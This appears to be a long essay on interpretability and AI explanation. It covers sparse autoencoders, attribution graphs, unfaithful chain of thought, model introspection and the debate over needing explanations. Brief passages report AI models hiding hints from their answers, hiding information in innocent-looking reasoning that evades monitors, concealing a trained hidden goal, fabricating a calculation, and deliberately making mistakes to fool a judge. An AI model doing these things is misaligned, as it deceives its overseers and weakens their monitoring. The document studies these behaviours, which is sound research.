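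Researchers can partly explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Adding the persona raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36 to 73 per cent, so it clearly affected how the replies came across. To find out where the "lol" came from, researchers could delete "uses slang" from the prompt and run the model again many times. This is close to what Weld and Bansal ask for, since it identifies a change that would have made a difference. But it doesn't explain how the model gets from the prompt to the reply.

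### Why single neurons are hard to read

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to find the internal features and computations that cause a network's outputs. A network is made of neurons, units whose values, called activations, change with the text. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as legal citations and Korean text. Researchers think this happens because networks need to represent far more concepts than they have neurons.

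As a toy example, suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent Texas, chess and rivers. Texas sets the two neurons to (1, 0), chess to (−0.5, 0.87) and rivers to (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron changes for all three concepts and the second for both chess and rivers, so neither neuron stands for one thing.

The next layer can still recover the concepts. To check for one, it multiplies each of the two current values by the corresponding value for that concept and adds the products. If only Texas is present, the check for Texas gives 1, and the checks for chess and rivers both give −0.5. The layer can treat negative results as absent, which gets all three right. If all three concepts are present, their values cancel out and every check gives 0. The scheme works for language because most concepts are absent from most sentences.

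Researchers try to undo this packing with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It turns the list of activations, x, into a much longer list, f, whose entries can't be negative, and then tries to rebuild x from f. In a common version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

(the squared error in rebuilding x) + λ × (the sum of the entries of f)

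The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. Researchers choose the number λ to set the balance between them. In the toy example, the ideal result would have one entry each for Texas, chess and rivers. Each entry is a feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts in which it is most active and guessing what those texts have in common, or by having another language model do this.

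### How a graph traces an answer

A list of features shows what a network may be representing, but not how it gets from the question to the answer. *Circuit Tracing*, by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduces a method for tracing those steps. The researchers first build a "replacement model" by substituting a more readable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, for the multi-layer perceptrons. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but the researchers train it to predict the perceptrons' output, so its features are steps in an approximate version of the calculation.

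The researchers then give the model one prompt and see which features become active. They calculate how much each feature adds to later features and to the score of the final answer, much as Watson's engineers could see what each score added to a candidate's total. After removing the small contributions and grouping similar features, they draw the rest as an attribution graph, with arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the answer. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model drew on one earlier word rather than another. It also leaves some contributions unexplained, because the replacement model doesn't match the original exactly.

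In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might just have associated Dallas and "capital" with Austin.

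In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for naming a capital and raised the score of "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to have used both methods at once.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* treats such graphs as a source of hypotheses, which the researchers test by interfering with the model. When they suppressed the Texas features, "Austin" became less likely. When they replaced those features with California features from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The second test is more convincing, because damaging almost any part of a network might spoil its answer, but very few changes would produce the right answer for a different state.

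"Because Dallas is in Texas, and Austin is the capital of Texas" is therefore a real reason for the output, and it is short enough for anyone to follow. Most people would have guessed it without examining the model, but a plausible guess can be wrong about how the machine works, just as Crafty's analysis of the bishop move may not have been Deep Blue's. The swap is evidence that Claude depended on the step through Texas. This kind of evidence can also contradict a model's account of itself, as it did with Claude's description of how it adds two numbers.

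Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this does not mean they can explain a quarter of what Claude writes. The cases they published are successes. The replacement model has about 30 million features, but even in these cases the method captures only a fraction of the computation, according to the blogger rakaar's summary of the paper's limitations in *Paper of the Day*.

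### Words the model is ready to use

Some of the same researchers have since looked for the parts of a model's processing that it could put into words, using a tool they call the Jacobian lens (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the tool measures how internal activations affect what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. Researchers can then see which words the activations on a new prompt would tend to make the model write later, even if it never writes them.

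In the Dallas example, researchers would hope to see "Texas" on this list before the model writes "Austin". Gurnee and colleagues report that such representations carry the intermediate steps of reasoning that the model doesn't write out, and that the model can report them, keep them active when asked to, and use them for many different tasks. If this is right, researchers can look for the model's reasons in representations already labelled with ordinary words, instead of guessing what a feature means.

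The tool is less useful for processing that the model can't put into words, which Gurnee and colleagues compare to the automatic processing in a human brain. This could be a serious gap in explaining how models pass the Turing test, because judges often decided by tone and style. A model may well produce a casual tone without representing anything like "sound casual" in a form the tool can find, though nobody seems to have checked.

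The paper's title comes from a theory of consciousness, and two of the neuroscientists who developed that theory wrote a commentary on the paper. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that the paper was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore a kind of peer review and not an independent replication. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has experiences.

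### Doubts about the features

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. They tested whether the autoencoders' features would help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used for training. The features did worse than linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's activations. Researchers fit a probe's weights to labelled examples, much as Watson's engineers fitted theirs to old clues. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

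Other researchers got similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding sparse autoencoders to simple methods brought no consistent improvement in detecting concepts, though the autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets. The simple methods could also match the autoencoders at finding misleading correlations in data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of them.

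In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga describes a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues that compared trained models with models that had learned nothing because their weights were still random. Sparse autoencoders, with another AI system labelling the features, seemed to work just as well on both. Agarriga blames the automatic labelling more than the autoencoders, and expects it to improve as AI systems write more specific descriptions. That may be right, but until the labelling improves, a sensible-sounding label is poor evidence that the network uses the concept.

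Other defenders of sparse autoencoders argue that critics have tested them on the wrong task. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) accepts that they are a poor way to act on concepts researchers already have in mind, but recommends them for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. The distinction is reasonable, because researchers can train a probe for harmful intent only after deciding to look for it and collecting examples, while someone who wants to know why a model wrote "ohio lol" doesn't know in advance which concepts to look for. But a discovery method that finds only a small part of a model's features could easily miss the one that mattered.

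These results don't invalidate the Dallas experiment, in which Anthropic's researchers used transcoders and checked the Texas features by swapping them and seeing the answer change. But the failures make it harder to trust the many features in such graphs that nobody has tested this way. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, some of the critics acknowledge that a future kind of sparse autoencoder might do better and say it is reasonable to keep working on one.

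Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since changed its aims as well as its tools. It no longer seeks a complete understanding of models, and now works on problems where it can measure whether a method helps make AI safe (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). Nanda cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when researchers were testing it. In that work, simple steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations, worked better than more complex methods.

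Nanda's reasons for this change are practical, and they do not amount to an admission that people will never understand language models. His team has limited time before much more powerful systems arrive, and it wants to spend that time on whatever reduces the danger. His decision supports the claim that people would not fully understand such a machine in practice, at least not soon. It is much weaker evidence that understanding one is impossible, since a research programme a few years old can fail for many reasons.

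### The models that judges talked to

The most detailed published traces are of Claude models, especially Claude 3.5 Haiku. The judges in the experiments talked to GPT-4.5, GPT-5, LLaMA-3.1-405B, ChatGPT 5.2 and GPT-4-Turbo, and nobody has yet published a trace of a reply that persuaded one of them. The models share the same basic design and training objective, so the same methods should work on all of them. But the results won't carry over directly, because each model learns its own features, and finding the Texas features in one model doesn't reveal where they are in another.

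A model's replies in a Turing test are also harder to explain than the answer to the prompt about Dallas. That prompt contains about a dozen words and has one right answer. In a 15-minute game, the model had to take account of the persona, the other instructions and a conversation of about 22 messages, and it could have replied in many acceptable ways. Explaining a reply would largely mean explaining why the model drew on one earlier message or instruction and not another. That depends on attention, which attribution graphs take as given.

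Outsiders could still start with LLaMA, because Meta has published its weights. Jones and Bergen have also published the transcripts of their five-minute games, including 139 in which a judge mistook LLaMA with the persona for the human. With enough computing power, a research team could trace how the model produced a reply that seemed to convince a judge, then change the features in the trace to see whether the model writes something else.

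## Could a machine that passes the test explain itself?

Tracing a reply through a model's features is slow, and it may seem unnecessary if we can just ask the machine to explain itself. A judge in the Turing test can ask about anything, including the witness's earlier answers. A machine that couldn't explain those answers, or whose reasons made no sense, would reveal that it was a machine. So a machine that passes must be able to give reasons as good as a person's, and we would be able to understand it by asking.

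Turing compared the imitation game to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has merely learned it by heart. In the exchange he imagined, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well in the first line of the witness's sonnet, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one.

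A machine that could keep this up would be much easier to question than Deep Blue, which could only make moves. But the argument also depends on the machine's reasons being faithful, meaning they describe the process that actually produced its answers.

### Good reasons and true reasons

The line about the summer's day is by Shakespeare. A witness who offers it as its own has presumably remembered it, and so wrote "summer's" because Shakespeare did. The witness's explanation, "It wouldn't scan", is still correct, and anyone can check it by counting syllables. But it only explains why the line is good, and would be just as correct if the witness had composed the line, remembered it or picked it at random from a list.

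The judge can compare the witness's reasons with what a person would say, but not with what happened inside the witness. A machine might even lose the game by explaining itself truthfully. In Turing's addition example, the witness takes thirty seconds and gives an answer that is off by 100. He doesn't explain the delay or the error there, but later in the paper he considers the objection that a judge could expose a machine by its perfect arithmetic, and replies that the machine would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

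If the machine did that here and the judge asked how it got 105621, the true explanation would be that it found the right answer almost at once, subtracted 100 and waited. To pass as human, it would do better to say that it forgot to carry a one.

A machine that plays the imitation game well conceals how it works. A language model in Jones and Bergen's experiments that typed "lol" because its persona used slang could hardly have given that reason without revealing that it was a machine.

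This shows that passing the test doesn't guarantee faithful explanations, but someone could take the same machine out of the game and ask it to be truthful. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tailor believable lies to the person it was talking to. A machine might also do what people often do and give a false explanation without lying, because it has no access to the true one.

### How well people explain themselves

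Psychologists have found that "reasons as good as a person's" is not a very high standard. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the classic paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study of theirs in which 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned the position when they explained their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it could have influenced them, virtually all said no.

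Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by inferring a plausible cause rather than observing the actual one. An outsider with the same ideas about stockings could have given the same explanation.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice, but in some rounds used a card trick to hand them the other one. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. In the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning details, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

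The most striking cases come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken claw that only the left half of his brain could see, and a snowy scene that only the right half could see. When they asked him to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand, which the left half controls, and a shovel with his left. They then asked him why. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow, and he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

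A sincere but false account like this is called a confabulation. Yampolskiy cites the split-brain experiments to support his view that all sufficiently complex intelligences are partly unexplainable. According to Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like*, Google's Peter Norvig has used people's poor explanations to argue against expecting better ones from machines. But in all three experiments, the researchers knew why the person had made the choice or where the explanation went wrong, because they had laid out the stockings, swapped the photographs and chosen the pictures. The experiments are therefore a reason to study a system from the outside, but poor evidence that nobody can explain it.

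They also don't show that introspection always fails. The researchers deliberately separated the real cause of a choice from the plausible one, and in everyday life the two are often the same. Someone who says she took an umbrella because of the forecast is probably right. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can be right in such cases, and that they know a good deal about what they are attending to, feeling or intending.

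In 1980, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people who think aloud while they solve a problem can report fairly accurately what is passing through their minds, but do worse when someone asks them afterwards to explain why they did something. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the photographs in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped the participants to recall in detail how they had chosen. The participants noticed 80 per cent of the swaps for those choices. The result shows that people usually miss the swaps partly because they don't pay attention, though someone can remember a choice well enough to notice a swap without knowing what caused the choice.

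### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about the capital of Texas, also studied how it adds two-digit numbers. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. The attribution graph showed two paths working in parallel. One path estimated the approximate size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a result near 92. The other path computed only the last digit. It used a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which gave a last digit of 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

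The researchers found the same table feature in surprising places. For example, it helped Claude complete an academic citation, where the year of publication is the journal's volume number plus the year before the journal began. When they replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature does this arithmetic.

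They then asked Claude how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. Schools teach this method, but the graph shows a different one. The researchers also traced the 95 in the conversation that contained this explanation, and found the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to add because training adjusted its weights until its answers were right, without anyone showing it a method. Claude's explanation resembles those of the shoppers, since anyone who knew how people usually add could have given it without examining Claude. The same explanation would have helped Turing's witness pass for human, although nobody had asked Claude to do that.

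Someone who asks "how did you get that?" often just wants a way to check the answer, and the school method is ideal for that. It is also partly faithful, since Claude did use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. The mistake in Claude's explanation matters more to someone who wants to know when the machine will go wrong. If Claude really carried, it could get a sum wrong by forgetting to carry, but not 31 + 54, where there is nothing to carry. With the two paths in the graph, a poor enough estimate of the size could still change that answer from 85 to 75 or 95.

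### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude gave its explanation after it had answered, so the explanation couldn't have affected the answer. Many newer models write a chain of thought, working through the problem in words before they answer. Since a model uses everything it has already written to choose the next token, a chain of thought can affect the answer. But the chain of thought may still leave out something else that affected the answer.

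Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included one that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user and one that offered information from an unethical source. If a hint changed the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

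Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions, and the hints changed a total of 10,276 answers. When a hint changed their answer, models acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did, so low rates aren't inevitable in language models.

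A keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise a hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A less sinister explanation is that models have learned to leave their working out of their answers. Either way, people who see only the final answer miss most of these acknowledgements.

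These percentages depend partly on how the cases are classified. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 cases in three different ways, and the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The percentages also depend heavily on the kind of hint. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. Perhaps a hint needs discussing only when it conflicts with the rest of the reasoning.

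Unfaithful reasoning also occurs outside artificial tests with planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then say yes to the reverse question in a new conversation. If it gave a sensible-looking argument each time, a general tendency to say yes would explain its answers better than either argument does. In this study, models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

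However, a chain of thought can be good evidence of how a model solved a hard problem. The tests with hints look at cases where the written reasoning may be unnecessary, since a model can use a hint that the answer is C without writing anything down. But a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before it produces the next token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, so the chain of thought is part of the calculation. In the same way, a person's written working for a long multiplication is good evidence of how they got the answer, although it doesn't reveal how they knew that 7 times 8 is 56.

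Researchers can test whether a chain of thought affects a model's answer by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, then seeing whether the answer changes. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models and found that the effect varied substantially from task to task. So reasoning written while working out a hard answer will tend to be more informative than a reason given afterwards, but its length doesn't show how much of it the model needed.

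Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can be very useful for monitoring a model even if it isn't completely faithful. Someone watching for harmful plans needs the plan to appear in the text, but doesn't need the text to mention everything that influenced the model. This is a lower standard than explaining an answer, but models may not always meet it. Roger and Greenblatt have shown that a model can hide information in reasoning that looks ordinary, and OpenAI has reported lower monitorability for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

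### Can a model observe itself?

We could trust a model's explanations more if it could detect what was going on inside it. Conversation alone can't show whether it can, because models have learned from many examples of people describing their own thoughts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore first put something inside the model, so that he knew what a correct report should contain.

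Lindsey, who had also led the study of Claude's addition, recorded a model's activations when it was asked about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference was a pattern that represented the word. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

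Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, noticed and correctly named the word on about 20 per cent of trials under the best conditions. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the thought from reading its own reply. The injections also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions. Lindsey stresses that models still fail most of the time, and that the colourful details in the successful reports may be made up.

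Another of Lindsey's experiments came closer to asking a model "why did you say that?" He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. But if he had injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. The experiment also shows that the self-report can easily be wrong, since the model, like the people with the swapped photographs, accepted a choice that somebody else had made.

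Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two models with public weights. One was LLaMA-3.1-405B, which Jones and Bergen had also tested. At its best layer, LLaMA detected 31.7 per cent of the injections but named only 12.9 per cent of them correctly. The other model, Qwen3-235B, detected up to 53.9 per cent, but about three-quarters of the wrong concepts it named were "apple".

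If the model had partly recognised the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is, and then guess. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. Some of the detections may also be false. Under one of the settings where the test worked best, Qwen reported 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, although it claimed to notice injected thoughts more often.

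Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models can even detect an injection. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations. Four models with public weights often reported these as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. They also point out that a simple program could produce correct reports without any self-examination, by printing "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number went above a threshold.

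Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models had to predict labels based on their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the models may have succeeded without any special knowledge of themselves.

Models do much better when they only have to identify where a disturbance happened. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, showed a model nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them and asked which. The finished base version of OLMo 3 32B chose the right sentence 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. But a linear probe trained on the model's activations found the sentence 99.1 per cent of the time. Early in the model's training, the probe was already right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model did no better than chance. Probes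 beat chance even on untrained networks with random weights.

The disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is very easy to find, so the model can report it without any general ability to examine its own reasoning. The result was also fragile, since the model's score fell from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent when Rubin and colleagues disturbed layer 6 instead of layer 0.

Other studies give more support to introspection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour, so it may have had information that the records lacked. But Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models which sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched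 those of other models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models do have privileged access to how they would respond, though success on one task doesn't readily carry over to another. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports a disturbance and where it says the disturbance occurred.

So we should not dismiss everything a model writes about itself as imitation. But explaining an answer is harder than noticing a disturbance or predicting one's own response. People can predict that a joke will make them laugh without being able to say why it is funny.

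### Checking what the machine says

Researchers can check a model's explanation against its internal computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two problems on which Claude's written reasoning looked equally convincing. One needed the square root of 0.64, and the researchers found internal features for the step Claude described, taking the square root of 64. The other needed the cosine of a large number. Claude claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no sign that it had. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, looking for steps that would lead to the suggested number.

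The backward reasoning is the more convincing evidence of an unfaithful explanation, because the researchers found a different process from the one Claude described. In the other case, they could have missed a calculation. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal. It was reluctant to reveal the goal when they asked directly, but they found features that represented it.

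With these checks, asking a machine to explain itself can still help us understand it. The machine can suggest a reason in ordinary words, and testing one specific suggestion is easier than searching a whole network for an explanation. If Claude had explained its answer "Austin" by mentioning Texas, for example, the researchers would have known which features to look for. People can test some suggestions without looking inside the machine, as a lender could with the missed payment.

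Looking inside a model takes much longer than asking it a question. Anthropic said in 2025 that its researchers needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. They also had access to Claude's activations, while a judge in the Turing test can only ask more questions.

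## Why might AI not need to be understandable to humans?

Faithful explanations are hard to get, and some researchers and philosophers think people should insist on fewer of them, or none. They differ on what to give up. For example, a hospital might do without a reason for each diagnosis a program makes, but still want the program's engineers to know how they built, trained and tested it.

### People are hard to explain too

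According to Axios, Peter Norvig, then Google's head of research, argued in a speech in Sydney on 22 June 2017 that future intelligent computers shouldn't have to explain their thinking. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* quotes his reason, that people also explain their decisions after making them and may get the explanations wrong. Norvig expected machine learning to work similarly, with developers training one system to find answers and another to explain them.

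He preferred to check a system's outputs. If a lender refuses him a loan and says he had too little collateral, he can't tell whether that was the reason or whether the lender disliked his skin colour. Such bias becomes visible only across many decisions. Suppose 100 white and 100 black applicants all offer the same collateral, and the lender accepts 70 of the white applicants and 40 of the black ones. Each refusal letter might mention collateral and look reasonable on its own. But all the applicants offered the same amount, so collateral can't be why the lender treated the two groups differently.

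This is a good argument for checking outputs, but it doesn't make explanations unnecessary. The 60 black applicants who were refused loans could learn from the count of decisions that the lender probably discriminates, but not which of them would otherwise have got a loan or what the lender needs to change. Norvig's own words were milder than the summary in Axios. He said it was good to have both an explanation and checks. In AI Podcast's *Peter Norvig*, he said he preferred to talk about trust, validation and verification rather than just explainability.

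Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a similar point about writing. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he describes someone halfway through a sentence who needs the next word. A word comes to mind because it fits, but the writer doesn't know how they decided that it fitted. They can make up an explanation afterwards, which Hinton thinks probably has some truth in it but leaves a lot out, because choosing the word involves more or less everything the writer ever learned. If people can't fully explain their own word choices, they are in a weak position to demand that a language model explain its choices.

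Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, based an argument about regulation on this comparison. They suspect that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are, so they hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. For example, judges give reasons, but a judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents afterwards for a way to justify it. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, although nobody can inspect how the judge reached it.

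Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing's behaviour by its physics, by its design, or by the beliefs and aims we attribute to it. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, we say that she is saving for a house, and we don't need a description of her brain states. Zerilli and colleagues think that people affected by a machine's decision need a similar explanation. A car insurer could tell a driver how much her age and night driving affected her price, or that she would have paid the lowest price if no more than a tenth of her driving had been at night.

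Zerilli and colleagues still want AI systems to give reasons for their outputs, and even support a legal right to an explanation, but they object to demands for a full technical account of a system's inner workings. In 2018, a House of Lords committee said that nobody should deploy AI with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this delayed some uses of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues reply that human decision-makers couldn't meet that standard either.

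Some experimental evidence suggests that people expect machines, more than humans, to explain their decisions. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues. The researchers think people object to opaque algorithms, but not to opaque judges and doctors, because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide. If they are right, the usual motive for demanding explanations from machines is partly a mistake, though there may be better reasons to demand them.

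Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that machines can be as transparent as people but argues that the hidden part of the process is more dangerous in a machine. Human brains evolved slowly, in similar environments, and work in much the same way from one person to the next. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. A racist loan officer will be racist in predictable ways, while a machine may develop new ways of being racist and of hiding it. Hill adds that if the machine also gives plausible explanations after the fact, they will disguise what would otherwise have alarmed people.

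Hill accepts that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and long observation had made it as predictable as they are. A program that a bank has used unchanged for twenty years comes closer to meeting these conditions than a language model whose maker replaces it every few months.

People explain themselves poorly, but researchers still study them. In *The Machines Learn But We Don't*, the statistician Roger Peng (2017) found Norvig's remark about people reasonable, but pointed out that whole fields, such as behavioural economics, study how people make decisions. Researchers can study a machine more thoroughly than a person because they can alter its activations and run it again on the same question.

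Everyday explanations are sometimes not enough. In 2018, an automatic system pushed down the nose of a Boeing 737 Max flown by Lion Air, and all 189 people on board died. A faulty sensor had sent the system the wrong angle for the aircraft. An explanation like the one about Mary would end there, because the system's response was reasonable given that reading. But to prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor.

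Zerilli and colleagues consider two other differences between people and machines, but their answers are less convincing. One program may decide millions of cases, far more than a loan officer does. They answer that a national supreme court also affects everyone, and that the standard should depend on what is at stake rather than on who or what decides. But supreme courts publish long written reasons, so the comparison supports asking for more explanation from a program with that much power. Copying a program causes another problem. Loan officers make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one refuses unfairly may succeed with another. If every bank uses the same program, she will meet the same mistake everywhere.

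People can also lose their jobs or go to prison for bad decisions, and machines can't. Zerilli and colleagues answer that punishment exists to counteract people's bad motives, which machines don't have. This overlooks the company behind the machine, which may well profit from a system that refuses too many claims. To decide whether the company was careless, a court would want to know how it built and tested the system. The comparison with people doesn't remove the need for this account of the procedure.

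### A good record instead of an explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. *The Legibility Problem* (Carter, 2026) mentions metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years and that researchers still don't fully understand. Doctors trust these drugs because of their effects on patients.

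Convincing medical theories have harmed many patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it. They got lung cancer more often than people who took neither, and the researchers stopped the trial early. If careful testing is a better guide than theory in medicine, it seems reasonable to judge a diagnostic program by its results.

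The comparison with aspirin doesn't justify knowing nothing about an AI, though. Nobody knew how aspirin worked in the body, but chemists knew what was in the tablet and could make identical ones, which is equivalent to having an account of the machine's procedure.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends a general version of this view, called computational reliabilism. According to reliabilists, a belief can be justified because it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Durán and Jongsma apply this to programs such as those that detect skin cancer in photographs. A doctor can be justified in believing the diagnosis if there is good evidence from outside the program that it is reliable, even though no human could follow its calculations.

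However, Durán and Jongsma argue that before acting, a doctor needs a justified belief in the diagnosis and must also consider what would be desirable for the patient. For instance, a program might be right that an operation would add a year to someone's life, but the patient might still prefer not to have it. Durán and Jongsma want doctors to train for this kind of work and to collaborate with data scientists. They also warn that even a reliable program may influence experts badly, or leave health workers without proper training if hospitals hand too many decisions over to it.

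Reliabilism doesn't require a reason for each output, but somebody still has to know how the developers designed and tested the program. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the arguments for this view compelling but still see reasons for fear, and they distinguish justified belief from justified action. Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, acknowledge that several commentators doubted reliabilism as an alternative to transparency. For example, a patient who asks why she needs an operation may not be satisfied to hear that the program is usually right, because she wants to know what it found in her case.

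Testing can limit how high a program's error rate is likely to be, even if nobody understands how the program works. If a program gets each case wrong with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting n cases right is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 0.05, so a program that makes no mistakes in 300 tests is unlikely to have an error rate above 1 per cent. In general, n flawless tests rule out error rates above roughly 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. To rule out more than one disastrous answer in a million conversations, testers would need about three million flawless conversations.

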